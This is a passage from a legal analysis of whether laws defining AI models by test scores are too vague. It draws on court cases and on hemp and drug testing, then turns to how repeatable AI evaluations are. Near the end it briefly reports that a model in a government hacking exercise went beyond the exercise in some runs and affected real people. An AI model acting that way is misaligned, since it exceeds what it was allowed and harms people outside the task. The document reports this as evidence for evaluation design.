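The most useful case for test-based coverage is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008). It concerned a federal crime of offering or requesting child pornography, which depended on what the speaker believed the material to be, or meant others to believe. An appeals court had struck the law down as vague, partly because it could imagine close cases. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that close cases arise under virtually any statute and that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt deals with them. When guilt depends on a fact, the law is vague because of "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is", not because the fact is hard to prove. Whether someone held a belief has a true or false answer, even if it is hard to prove, while whether conduct is "annoying" is a matter of opinion.

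A prosecutor would argue that a test score, like a belief, is a fact to be proved. Either the model solved at least 120 of the 200 tasks or it didn't. If the developer objects that the testers marked seven answers wrongly or used the wrong version, it is disputing the proof, not the clarity of the rule. If the court has a reasonable doubt about the seven answers, it acquits.

The developer's best reply is that the model may have no score until someone settles the test protocol. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it solves about 60 of the 200 tasks. With three attempts it solves about 131, because its chance of failing all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. With ten attempts it solves about 194. A law that covers models "able to solve 60% of the tasks" without giving the number of attempts could refer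 to any of these correct scores, just as "the current rate of wages" could mean $3.00 or $4.05.

If both sides would still disagree about whether the law applies after accepting every measurement, the law is indeterminate and better evidence won't help. If accepting the measurements would settle the dispute, the difficulty is only one of proof. An open test protocol leaves the law indeterminate, while a complete one leaves only questions of proof.

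A test score depends much more on the measuring procedure than a car's speed does. A car has a speed whether or not anyone measures it, and decent instruments will roughly agree on it. This weakens the argument prosecutors might make that laws often leave the measuring method open, as speed limits usually do. A court could fill the gap from established professional practice if there were any, but NIST remarked in early 2026 that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge, which would hurt the prosecution's case.

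Variation between runs is a harder case. A model might solve 114 tasks in one run and 126 in the next under the same protocol. If the law doesn't specify the number of runs, both results are correct, and the law has the same problem as in *Connally*. If it specifies the average of five official runs, there is only one figure to find. A legislature could also use the model's underlying success rate, meaning its average over an unlimited number of runs. Nobody can observe that rate exactly, but it is a definite quantity once the protocol is fixed, so the uncertainty is a matter of proof.

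*Williams* is less helpful on notice, because people generally know what they believe, but a developer doesn't know its model's score until someone runs the test. The case therefore supports a test-based crime only if the developer has a real chance to run the test, or have someone else run it, before doing what the law punishes.

### Recent rulings on AI laws

No American court appears to have ruled on a law that covers models by their test results. Three decisions from early 2026 give some idea of how judges read new technology statutes, though two are preliminary.

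California requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed that the statute was too vague because it did not define "dataset" or "data point". Judge Jesus Bernal thought this claim unlikely to succeed, in a March 2026 ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He reasoned that the statute makes up for the loose phrase "high-level summary" by listing twelve topics that the summary must cover. xAI had also used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and hadn't alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards. The judge stressed that the record was thin and that later evidence might change the result. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,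 and the Knight Institute filed a brief there in July, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The appeal appeared to be still pending in early December.

By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises its models with benchmark scores would find it hard to claim that it does not understand the term "benchmark score". The developer would have a better argument if its announcements gave different scores for the same model under different settings.

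In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes. The law banned recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). CBN's *Babylon Bee Wins Major Free Speech Case Against Hawaii's Satire Censorship Law* quotes her objection that the law required no actual harm and left officials to judge the risk by their own "value judgments and biases". The case involved political satire, which gets the strongest protection, so a law on model releases would probably face a less strict test. But a clause covering models that pose "unacceptable risk" in the authority's opinion is similar, because it also leaves officials to judge the risk.

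In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a case about children's privacy and safety online, the Ninth Circuit found the terms "materially detrimental", "well-being" and "best interests of children" probably too vague, according to the law firm Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). California argued that family law already gave "best interests of children" a meaning, but the judges refused to import it. If legislators rely on the research literature to give "dangerous capability" its meaning, a court might likewise refuse to import that meaning.

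### Foreseeability in Europe

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment for an act that was not a crime when the person committed it. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that the article also requires the law to define offences clearly. Greek courts had convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism, a loosely defined offence, after he discussed religion with a neighbour. The Court found that the conviction breached his freedom of religion but not Article 7. It reasoned that people can rely on judicial decisions as well as the wording of a statute, and Greek courts had published a settled body of decisions on proselytism. The first developer prosecuted under a new AI statute would have no such decisions to consult.

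The law in *Cantoni v. France* (1996) is closer to a capability threshold, because it classified products partly by what they do. French law let only pharmacists sell medicinal products. The definition included anything presented as treating or preventing disease, and anything people might take to restore, correct or modify the body's functions. Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager, was convicted of selling products such as vitamin C and antiseptics. He pointed out that French courts had disagreed about products like these.

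The European Court found no violation. It reasoned that definitions by general category often have grey areas, which is acceptable if the law is clear in the large majority of cases. It also said that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, especially people in business, who should take particular care over the risks of their trade. The Court noted that France's highest court had ruled consistently.

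Drafters could use *Cantoni*, which is more generous than *Connally*, to defend a fairly general capability clause. But a lawyer who can explain what "medicinal product" means cannot predict how a model will score, so the developer needs an engineer and an agreed test as well as a lawyer. "The large majority of cases" is also ambiguous. Thousands of small models fall obviously below any serious hacking threshold, but most developers who need to know whether their model is covered are working close to it.

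Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights takes the same approach to crimes. In the *Intertanko* case (2008), shipping organisations complained that a directive on pollution from ships punished "serious negligence" without defining it. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive because national legal systems already used the concept. The term "high-impact capabilities" has no comparable history in those systems.

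A legislature cannot avoid Article 7 just by calling a penalty administrative. The European Court of Human Rights considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the sanction, and will often treat a fine meant to punish and deter as a criminal penalty. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act might well be one. A decision that only determines whether a model is covered punishes nobody, so it has to meet only the general standard of legal certainty. The retailer Zalando has already lost a legal certainty argument over its classification as a very large online platform.

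### The principle of legality in China

If the code did not mention an act, China's Criminal Law of 1979 let courts punish it by analogy with the most similar crime in the code. The 1997 revision abolished this. Article 3 now lets courts convict and punish only for acts that the law expressly makes crimes. Formally, this is the same principle as in Europe.

Some offences in China's Criminal Law remain very broad. Article 225, on illegal business operations, ends with a clause covering other illegal operations that seriously disrupt the market. Chinese scholars call such offences "pocket crimes" because prosecutors can fit many kinds of conduct into them. In 2016, a court in Inner Mongolia convicted a farmer, Wang Lijun, under this article for buying and reselling corn without a licence. The Supreme People's Court ordered a retrial, and the retrial court acquitted him in 2017 because it found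 his conduct less harmful than the crimes the article lists.

A Chinese court would be less likely than an American one to refuse to apply a loose capability clause, because Chinese courts do not strike down national statutes as unconstitutional. A developer would instead have to argue for a narrow reading, as in the corn case. In practice, the Supreme People's Court often provides clarity through its interpretations, which set numerical limits for many crimes. Such an interpretation could set the 120-task figure instead of the statute, and developers would have fair warning if it were published before the model's release.

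### Five versions of the 200-task clause

The clause requires a security review before a developer releases a covered model. The verdicts below are predictions, made by analogy, of how American and European courts would rule. They assume that the law also specifies the exact version of the model to test.

| Version | In a criminal statute | In an administrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| No test named: "able to solve 60% of expert hacking tasks" | Probably too vague in the US, doubtful in Europe | Probably valid if duties start with an official decision |
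| Fixed, published tasks and protocol | Probably valid | Almost certainly valid |
| Protocol revised after training began | Probably valid for later releases only | Probably valid with time to adjust |
| Threshold set by "the most advanced models" | Probably too vague | Probably valid if duties start with an official decision |
| Unpublished tasks | Probably invalid, unless the crime is ignoring an official decision | Probably valid if the developer can get a result before release |

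**No test named.** Nobody can tell which test the legislature meant the 60% score to apply to, so this version has the same defect as the law in *Connally*. A European prosecutor could cite *Cantoni*, but would lack the settled court decisions that helped France in that case. An administrative rule has a better chance because the authority can name the test by regulation and tell each developer when its duties begin. The authority should not fine anyone for earlier conduct. Chrysler once defeated a car recall because the regulator had not made clear how to position a device in a safety test.

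A rule that uses a **fixed protocol** is clear enough under the reasoning in *Williams*, provided the protocol is complete. It has to specify the number of attempts and runs, the tools, the computing budget and the marking method. If a second language model marks the answers and its maker withdraws it, nobody can run the test as written. Hacking tasks avoid this problem when software can check whether the break-in worked. National rules on defining offences by reference to other texts may also require the legislature to adopt the protocol itself.

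Suppose the developer of the model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt starts training in March. The protocol then allows one attempt per task, and the developer expects the model to solve 60 tasks. In June the authority publishes a new protocol that allows three attempts and takes effect in September, which raises the expected result to 131. If the developer releases the model in October without a review, it breaks a rule that it has had four months' notice of. If it had released the model in August, a later prosecution for that release would violate Article 7 and the US Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws.

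The case is harder if the model is already on sale in September. Continuing to sell access is new conduct, and the law can require a review before sales continue. But if the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies other people have, and punishing it for their continued circulation would come close to punishing the original release. An administrative rule can address this with a transition period. EU law doesn't generally entitle companies to expect rules to stay the same, but they can challenge a sudden change that gives them no time to adjust.

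The phrase "the most advanced models" sets a threshold that moves with rivals' results, and the clause doesn't settle whether it includes unreleased models. It closely resembles the "current rate of wages", which also varied with time and with which employers were surveyed. The phrase is workable in the EU's AI Act largely because the Commission can decide individual cases and can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. If an authority published a reference score and the protocol behind it every quarter, the threshold would be fixed between updates, and a criminal statute could probably apply it to models released after each publication.

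If the 200 tasks are unpublished, there is still a definite answer to whether a model solves 120 of them. The problem is notice, because the developer cannot find out the answer for itself. In *Heinrich* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that an unpublished annex to an EU regulation could not bind individuals. The annex listed items banned on board aircraft, and airport security in Vienna had stopped Gottfried Heinrich from boarding with tennis rackets under the regulation.

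The authority could reply that exam candidates don't see the questions beforehand either, but do know the syllabus and the pass mark. This is a fair answer if the authority publishes its protocol and sample tasks, and tests any model on request before release. A developer that can get an official result for its own model has the kind of opportunity to clarify the law that counted in the village's favour in *Hoffman Estates*. A criminal statute is safer if the offence is releasing a model without a review after receiving a coverage determination. The developer then knows at the time of release that the model is covered, even if it didn't know this during training.

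Secret tasks also leave room for arbitrary enforcement. Officials who choose the tasks after seeing a model could pick ones that it will pass or fail. Depositing the full set of tasks with an independent body before the first test would remove most of the suspicion that officials had done this.

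## Court cases in which a laboratory test decided whether a law applied

Courts have hardly dealt with AI test scores, but they have long applied laws that cover a car, a crop or a drug depending on its test results. In several of these cases, both sides accepted the measurements but disagreed about how precisely the regulator had described the test, or whether a company could have known how officials would run it.

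### A crash-test dummy without a proper specification

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets the US government set safety standards for cars, which it must state "in objective terms". In 1971 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard requiring new cars from August 1975 to protect people in a crash even if nobody had fastened a seat belt. In practice, this meant fitting airbags. Engineers would test a car by crashing it into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour with dummies in the seats. The car would pass if the forces on the dummies' heads and chests stayed within set limits.

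Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers challenged the rule before it took effect. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit gave a demanding definition of "objective". A test must give identical results when testers duplicate the conditions exactly, a rational procedure must be able to demonstrate the result decisively, and compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

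The dummy did not meet this definition. NHTSA had adopted a specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers that allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. It also defined the construction of the head and chest loosely. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars and get different readings. The engineers' own subcommittee had warned that the specification described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

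NHTSA replied that a better specification was coming. Until then, the agency said, it would disregard a failed government test if the manufacturer had properly passed its own test and the difference in results came from the dummies. The court called this assurance "illusory" because officials would have to make as many as three subjective judgments before a manufacturer could benefit from it.

The judges held that the government could make companies develop safety technology that didn't yet exist, but could not also expect them to invent the measuring device. They struck down only the paragraph on the dummy, and told NHTSA to postpone the deadline until a reasonable time after it had issued a proper specification for it.

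Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He argued that the Act required only the safety standard to be objective, not the methods for checking compliance, and that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save lives. The new specification came quickly. According to Rhule, in a paper for NHTSA, the agency created a separate part of its regulations for dummies in 1973. But the airbag rule still "foundered both in the courts and in Congress", as a later appeals court put it in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, so the dummy was only one of the rule's problems.

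An AI evaluation can have a similar defect when a second language model marks the answers. That model is part of the measuring apparatus, as the dummy was, and two models that both fit a loose description may give different scores. When software checks whether a break-in succeeded, the result is much closer to an instrument reading.

The demand for identical results looks harder to meet, since a model's answers usually vary from run to run. Read literally, it might rule out most AI evaluations. However, in its final instruction to NHTSA, the court asked only for "comparable results among testing agencies", and an average over several runs could satisfy that if different laboratories got similar averages.

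A developer could not rely on this case everywhere, because the court was applying the word "objective" in a particular statute and expressly did not decide whether the standard was unconstitutionally vague. A legislature that wanted the same safeguard for AI would have to write it into the implementing law. It could also copy the Safety Act's provision for immediate review, which let manufacturers challenge the test years before anyone had to pass it. Without such a provision, a company may have to wait until the authority takes action against it before it can challenge the test.

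### One metal block in two positions

The second Chrysler case concerned a test with well-defined equipment but incomplete instructions. NHTSA's Standard 210 covers the anchorages that hold seat belts to a car. A machine pulls on the belt through an L-shaped metal block that represents a human pelvis. The force rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds, and the anchorage must then withstand it for another 10 seconds. The standard did not specify where on the seat to place the block.

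Chrysler tested the seat belt anchorages for its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus cars with the test block against the seat back, and the design passed. A laboratory working for NHTSA later placed the block further forward to keep the buckles and webbing from breaking. In that test, one anchorage gave way after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds, and NHTSA sought a recall of about 91,000 cars.

Chrysler repeated the laboratory's test and got a similar failure, so neither side disputed the other's measurements. In the terms of *United States v. Williams*, they disagreed about which fact the law referred to, so better proof would not have resolved the dispute.

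NHTSA relied on a 1991 notice that when a standard left a test condition open, officials would presume that a car had to pass however that condition was set. The agency also argued that Chrysler should have consulted a different standard to find the right range of positions, 2 to 6.5 inches from the seat back.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998) rejected both arguments. The notice did not discuss the block and was far too general to direct a manufacturer to another standard. NHTSA's diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had run the test that way. Even the laboratory's forward position did not fully match the range that NHTSA was defending. The judges thought Chrysler could not have known what the agency required.

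The government also argued that a recall is not a punishment and therefore requires no warning. The court disagreed, because a recall costs a company a great deal of money and deprives it of property just as a fine does. An American authority that ordered a developer to withdraw a model would probably face the same objection, even if it imposed no fine.

The court took its test of fair notice from its own 1995 decision in *General Electric Co. v. EPA*, which did not involve a laboratory threshold. General Electric was dismantling old electrical transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The rules required the company to flush the transformers with solvent and then destroy the contaminated liquid. General Electric first distilled the used solvent to reuse the clean part and burn the rest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the rules did not allow this extra step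 and fined the company $25,000.

The court accepted the EPA's reading of its rules as permissible but cancelled the fine. A company acting in good faith has to be able to identify the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty", and the rules were too unclear for that. The EPA's own regional offices had been confused about them. An agency's interpretation can therefore be valid for the future even if the agency can't penalise a company for having read the rule differently in the past.

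Most disputes about elicitation would resemble the one about the block. If the protocol didn't specify the number of attempts, the model that solves about 60 tasks with one attempt each and 131 with three could fall below the 120-task threshold in the developer's test and above it in the authority's. An authority that had published sample results based on one attempt would find it very hard to defend a penalty based on three.

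The court did not rule out the presumption in the 1991 notice, since its objection was that NHTSA had failed to make the requirement clear. A treaty might therefore adopt the same presumption and cover any model that reaches the threshold under any test conditions. But "any position" of a seat belt means a few inches of travel, which an engineer can check in full, while nobody can try every prompt and tool on an AI model. The treaty would need to limit the test conditions, for example to a list of permitted tools and a maximum computing budget.

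The ruling also did not affect the government's separate power under the Act to recall cars for safety defects, since the car in this case had failed a standard but was not alleged to have a defect. If an AI law gave the authority a similar power over models it could show to be dangerous, the authority could still act against them when the test protocol had a gap.

### A crop that becomes an illegal drug above 0.3%

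Hemp farmers have much the same difficulty as AI developers, because they invest before they get the test result. Hemp and marijuana are the same plant species. Since 2018, US law has treated the plant as lawful hemp if it contains no more than 0.3% by dry weight of THC, its main intoxicating compound. A farmer can choose a low-THC variety but can't be sure when planting that the crop will pass.

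The federal regulations, which the government's online code, the eCFR, reproduces, specify much of the test. A trained agent takes samples no more than 30 days before the expected harvest, by cutting the top five to eight inches of the flowering part of the plant. The laboratory must count both THC and THCA, an acid in the plant that turns into THC when someone heats it. If the method leaves the THCA intact, the laboratory multiplies that figure by 0.877 to allow for the lost mass. For a sample with 0.05% THC and 0.34% THCA, the calculation is:

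Total THC = (0.877 × 0.34%) + 0.05% ≈ 0.35%

A result of 0.35% is above the 0.3% limit, but the crop may still pass. The laboratory must also report its measurement uncertainty, and the crop complies if the range around the result includes 0.3% or less. With an uncertainty of ±0.06 percentage points, the range runs from 0.29% to 0.41%, so the farmer can sell the crop. The regulation gives this example. The margin works in the farmer's favour, much like a guard band in anti-doping.

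A more precise laboratory could fail the same crop, because an uncertainty of ±0.04 points would give a range of 0.31% to 0.39%. Laboratories must use validated methods, but the testing rules in the eCFR do not cap the uncertainty they may report. A farmer who thinks a result is wrong may ask for another test before harvest, including from a different laboratory, and so has some reason to prefer a less precise one. An AI treaty that copied this rule should probably set the margin itself. With a margin of ±5 percentage points, for example, a score of 63% would not put a model over a 60% threshold, whichever laboratory ran the test.

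The regulations treat a crop that fails the test as marijuana, and the result is "conclusive evidence" that the crop does not comply. The farmer must either have it destroyed or retest it after removing the flowers or shredding the plants. But a farmer who made reasonable efforts to grow hemp does not commit even a negligent violation unless the crop exceeds 1.0% THC.

| Total THC in the sample (±0.06 points) | What happens to the crop | What happens to the farmer |
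|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | The farmer may sell it | Nothing |
| 0.70% | Disposal or treatment | No violation if the farmer made reasonable efforts |
| 1.40%, through negligence | Disposal or treatment | A corrective plan for at least two years, but no prosecution |
| 1.40%, grown knowingly | Disposal or treatment | Loss of the licence and a report to the US Attorney General and the chief law enforcement officer of the state or tribal territory |

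A farmer with three negligent violations in five years loses the licence for the next five years. The margin for uncertainty applies only to the 0.3% limit, so a result of 1.03% counts as above the negligence threshold.

This is a good model for test-based coverage because it separates an item's legal status from its owner's guilt. A treaty could likewise let an authority hold back any model that reached the threshold, but penalize only developers who had been careless or had hidden a result. Careful developers would still face financial risk, just as a farmer who did everything right can still lose a whole crop.

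Under the regulations, the margin counts only for compliance with the hemp programme and does not affect the statutory definitions of hemp and marijuana. The crop at 0.35% therefore passes under the farming rules, but its status under drug law is less clear. A developer could face the same uncertainty if an AI statute contained the threshold and a regulation contained the margin. The legislature should write the margin, or a reference to it, into the offence as well.

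### When the number is clear but measures the wrong thing

The 2018 statute counted only delta-9 THC, the best-known form of the compound. Companies soon sold products containing delta-8 THC, a similar compound that is also intoxicating. In *AK Futures LLC v. Boyd Street Distro* (2022), a maker of delta-8 vaping products sued a seller of counterfeits. The seller argued that trademark law couldn't protect an illegal product. The Ninth Circuit held that the products were probably lawful, because the statute's definition of hemp covered extracts with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC. The court added that if Congress had created a loophole by accident, Congress would have to close it.

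Omitting THCA mattered even more for smoked products. Dried flower with 0.2% delta-9 THC and 20% THCA passes a limit of 0.3% delta-9 THC. If the test also counts the THC that THCA becomes when heated, the total is about 17.7%, almost 60 times the limit.

Congress narrowed the definition of hemp in November 2025. The 0.3% limit will apply to total THC, including THCA (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The new definition will also limit a finished product to 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container, so a drink with 10 milligrams would have 25 times the permitted amount.

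These changes were due to take effect on 12 November 2026, but President Trump signed a law on 2 September that moved most of them to 11 December (Hasse, 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). Only the exclusion of cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes THC) that the plant cannot produce naturally took effect on the original date. Shops get no extra time to sell their remaining stock, according to Reed (2026, *THC ban takes effect in days*). A Senate bill introduced in November would raise the concentration limit to 1%.

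A gummy that is lawful hemp on 10 December may therefore be illegal the next day, even if its ingredients stay the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* confirms that products outside the new definition will count as marijuana or as controlled THC. Sellers had ample notice of the 0.4-milligram figure, since Congress enacted it more than a year earlier. It is less certain which compounds count towards it. According to a brief from the Wisconsin Legislature (2026), they include any cannabinoid that the US health secretary determines has effects similar to THC's or is marketed as having them. A seller therefore needs to know whether the secretary has decided that a compound counts, as well as how much of it a chemist measures in the gummy.

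People drafting AI rules could repeat the mistake Congress made in 2018. A threshold for hacking ability that counted only tasks a model completed without tools might be clear and repeatable, yet leave out a model that became dangerous once it had ordinary hacking software. Under the reasoning in *AK Futures*, a court would probably apply the threshold as written and leave the legislature to correct it.

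### Britain's ban on anything that affects the mind

Each time the British government banned a new recreational drug by name, manufacturers altered the molecule slightly and sold the result as a "legal high". The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 therefore defines substances by their effects. It covers anything that, when consumed, can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicinal products, among others. Supplying a covered substance carries a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

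The Act has no numerical threshold and no prescribed test. The argument for it is similar to the argument for capability thresholds, because chemists can make new molecules that a list of banned ones doesn't cover, much as more efficient training can produce capable models that stay below a compute limit.

The government's scientific advisers doubted that prosecutors could prove a psychoactive effect. In July 2015 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs wrote to the Home Secretary that the only definitive evidence of psychoactivity is human experience, which researchers have usually not documented for a new compound. Laboratory tests on cells or receptors can indicate how a substance is likely to act on the brain, but the council warned that such indirect evidence might not stand up in court. The Home Office nevertheless based its forensic plans largely on these tests, with expert witnesses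 to interpret them.

The first serious problem in court came from a different part of the definition. In August 2017, prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed at the Crown Courts in Taunton and Southwark. Nobody seriously doubted that the gas affects the mind, but hospitals use it as an anaesthetic and for pain relief, so the defendants could argue that it was an exempt medicinal product. The judge in Taunton agreed.

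The Court of Appeal took the other view that October in *R v Chapman and others*. The legal definition of a medicinal product comes from the EU, like the one in *Cantoni v. France*, and the EU's Court of Justice had already held that it does not include substances people take only to get high. The canisters in these cases were for recreational use and offered no health benefit, so the exemption did not apply. Two canisters of the same gas can thus have different legal status, depending on the use the supplier intends.

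In a second appeal, *R v Rochester* (2018), the defence argued that the Act did not cover nitrous oxide if it affected the nervous system only indirectly. The court held that indirect effects count too. The ruling cast doubt on the legal position of poppers, a group of inhaled chemicals. In 2016 ministers had accepted the council's advice that poppers fell outside the Act because they act on blood vessels and reach the brain only indirectly, and shops had relied on that view. Ministers later asked the council whether to exempt poppers expressly.

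The Home Office's November 2018 review of the Act found that shops had largely stopped selling these substances openly and that use had fallen among the general population. Some sales had moved to street dealers, and use of synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The fall in open sales suggests that a broad definition can change behaviour without much testing, since most shopkeepers knew why customers were buying their products. It does not show that the definition works for an unfamiliar substance whose effects are in dispute.

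In November 2023 the government went against the council's advice and added nitrous oxide by name to the list of drugs controlled under the older Misuse of Drugs Act. Nitrous oxide was the best-known substance covered by the 2016 Act's general definition. The government mainly wanted to make possession an offence, which the 2016 Act generally does not do.

The British courts were much more tolerant than the judges in the Chrysler cases. They did not require Parliament to specify a test, and they left the effect of the substance to expert evidence and the jury. A British prosecutor in an AI case could argue from this that a general capability clause is enforceable without an agreed protocol. The argument would be strongest for a model that criminals had already used to break into real networks, because its abilities would be as well known as the effects of laughing gas. A newly trained model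 is more like a new compound, so the council's warning about indirect evidence still applies to it.

The British Act also gives suppliers some protection that a rule based only on a test score would not. A supplier is guilty only if they knew or suspected, or ought to have known or suspected, that the substance was psychoactive, and either knew that people were likely to take it for its effects or were reckless about that. But *Rochester* shows that when a statute contains only a general definition, official advice about a product can turn out to be wrong years later, and the people who followed it may have sold an illegal product.

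### When the result depends on the tester's skill

An AI score depends on the person running the test far more than any of these measurements do. The seat-belt result changed with the position of the block, but Chrysler's engineers could reproduce the laboratory's failing result by moving the block. A careless laboratory can get the THC figure wrong, but a better one can correct it because the sample contains a definite amount. When a skilled team gets a model to solve 130 tasks and an ordinary team gets it to solve 96, the difference may come from the ordinary team's worse prompts or tools rather than from a mistake.

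Testers also find better ways to use a model over time, which can raise its score without any change to the model. A seat-belt anchorage made in 1995, by contrast, doesn't become weaker because engineers have learned a new way to pull on it. Under a rule with a 60% threshold, a model that scored 48% at release and 65% a year later would become covered after its developer had already released it.

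*Chrysler* and *General Electric* would protect that developer from a penalty for the original release if it had followed the published protocol. They are much less useful for deciding what should happen next. Congress can make a gummy illegal overnight because shops can take it off the shelf. Similarly, the authority can order a company to stop offering a model on its own servers. But if the developer has published the weights, people holding copies would need to know about the new result before a court could fairly punish them for using or sharing the model.

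## How repeatable the results of AI tests are

The court that rejected NHTSA's crash-test dummy wanted different laboratories to get comparable results from the same car. To satisfy such a court, an AI evaluation has to be repeatable, meaning one laboratory gets much the same score when it reruns the test, and reproducible, meaning a second laboratory gets much the same score too. Researchers have published plenty of evidence about what changes a score within one laboratory, but much less about whether two laboratories agree, partly because laboratories rarely run the same protocol on the same model.

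### Different laboratories and different tests

The closest thing to an experiment on reproducibility is a series of joint exercises by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The US Department of Commerce reported afterwards that small differences in method could affect the results. The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the hacking tests. The participants' paper, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), says they mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and were less concerned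 with the models' scores. The exercises are therefore decent evidence that differences in method affect results, but they give a court little idea of how large the effect is.

The choice of test can matter at least as much as the choice of laboratory. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports one OpenAI model's results on three sets of hacking tests. On FrontierCyber, in which a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks. On the third set, it solved 20 of 22 short challenges (91%) at least once.

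A rule with a 60% threshold would cover this model on the easy challenges and the short ones, but not on the complete attacks. The 91% was also scored more generously, because a single success on a challenge was enough. A legislature could not safely refer to "hard" challenges either, because GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard set than on the medium one. So did the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 17% on the hard set and 15% on the medium one.

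### Attempts, computing budget and model version

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives unusually detailed results for repeated runs of one model. The test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. On these results, a rule covering any model that finishes at least once in ten attempts would apply to it, but a rule requiring success in most attempts would not. If the authority ran the test only once, the model would have roughly a 30% chance of being covered.

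Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve it further. The result therefore depends on spending as well as on the model, and a richer laboratory could get a higher score without doing anything wrong.

Anthropic then supplied a newer checkpoint, a version saved at a different point in the model's development. It completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which would put it over a threshold of one half. With only ten attempts, luck might explain the rise. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had never done. Both checkpoints had the same product name, so a coverage determination that named only "Claude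 Mythos Preview" would be ambiguous.

The earlier checkpoint failed the industrial simulation by getting stuck in the parts that involved ordinary office computing, and AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A treaty threshold for industrial sabotage could miss a capable model that got stuck in the same way.

Tests of behaviour need even more repetition when the behaviour is uncommon. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If each run had the same chance of this, a tester who did five runs would miss it about 31% of the time. AISI had deliberately left internet access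 on, as was its standard practice at the time, but it no longer does so. A laboratory that followed AISI's current practice would therefore test under different conditions and could not properly check the finding.

### Adding or removing tools

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Each agent attempted the full set once with web search and once without, and could write and run its own code both times.

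| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 52% |

With a threshold of 60%, web search would not change which of these models the rule covered. With a threshold of 50%, the rule would cover GLM 5.3 only when it was tested without web search. Chandra and colleagues think the changes are within the statistical uncertainty of a single run, so the results do not establish that web search makes GLM worse. Whatever their cause, changes of this size could affect whether the rule covers a company's model if it scores within ten points of the threshold.

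Much of GLM's drop came from a group of linked problems. When it had web search, the agent made an early sign error that carried through to later answers. A legal test should probably avoid linked tasks, or count each group as one, because otherwise a single error can count against a model several times.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems with web search and 46 without it, but the two sets of problems differed. With search, it repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem that it had solved without search. On another, it set up an equation correctly only when it had search. Two laboratories could therefore report identical totals and still disagree about which tasks the model can do, which would matter a great deal if the law gave extra weight to a few dangerous tasks.

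*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, compared answers with and without tools. Across 209 pairs of answers, tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. On one set of problems, tools reduced the number of parts that a GPT model got wrong from 21 to 12, but the model completed only two more whole problems. GLM completed 13 whole problems with tools and 14 without. Tools would therefore have clearly raised the GPT model's score under a treaty that gave credit for each part, but would have made little difference under one that counted only complete solutions.

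### Mistakes in the marking

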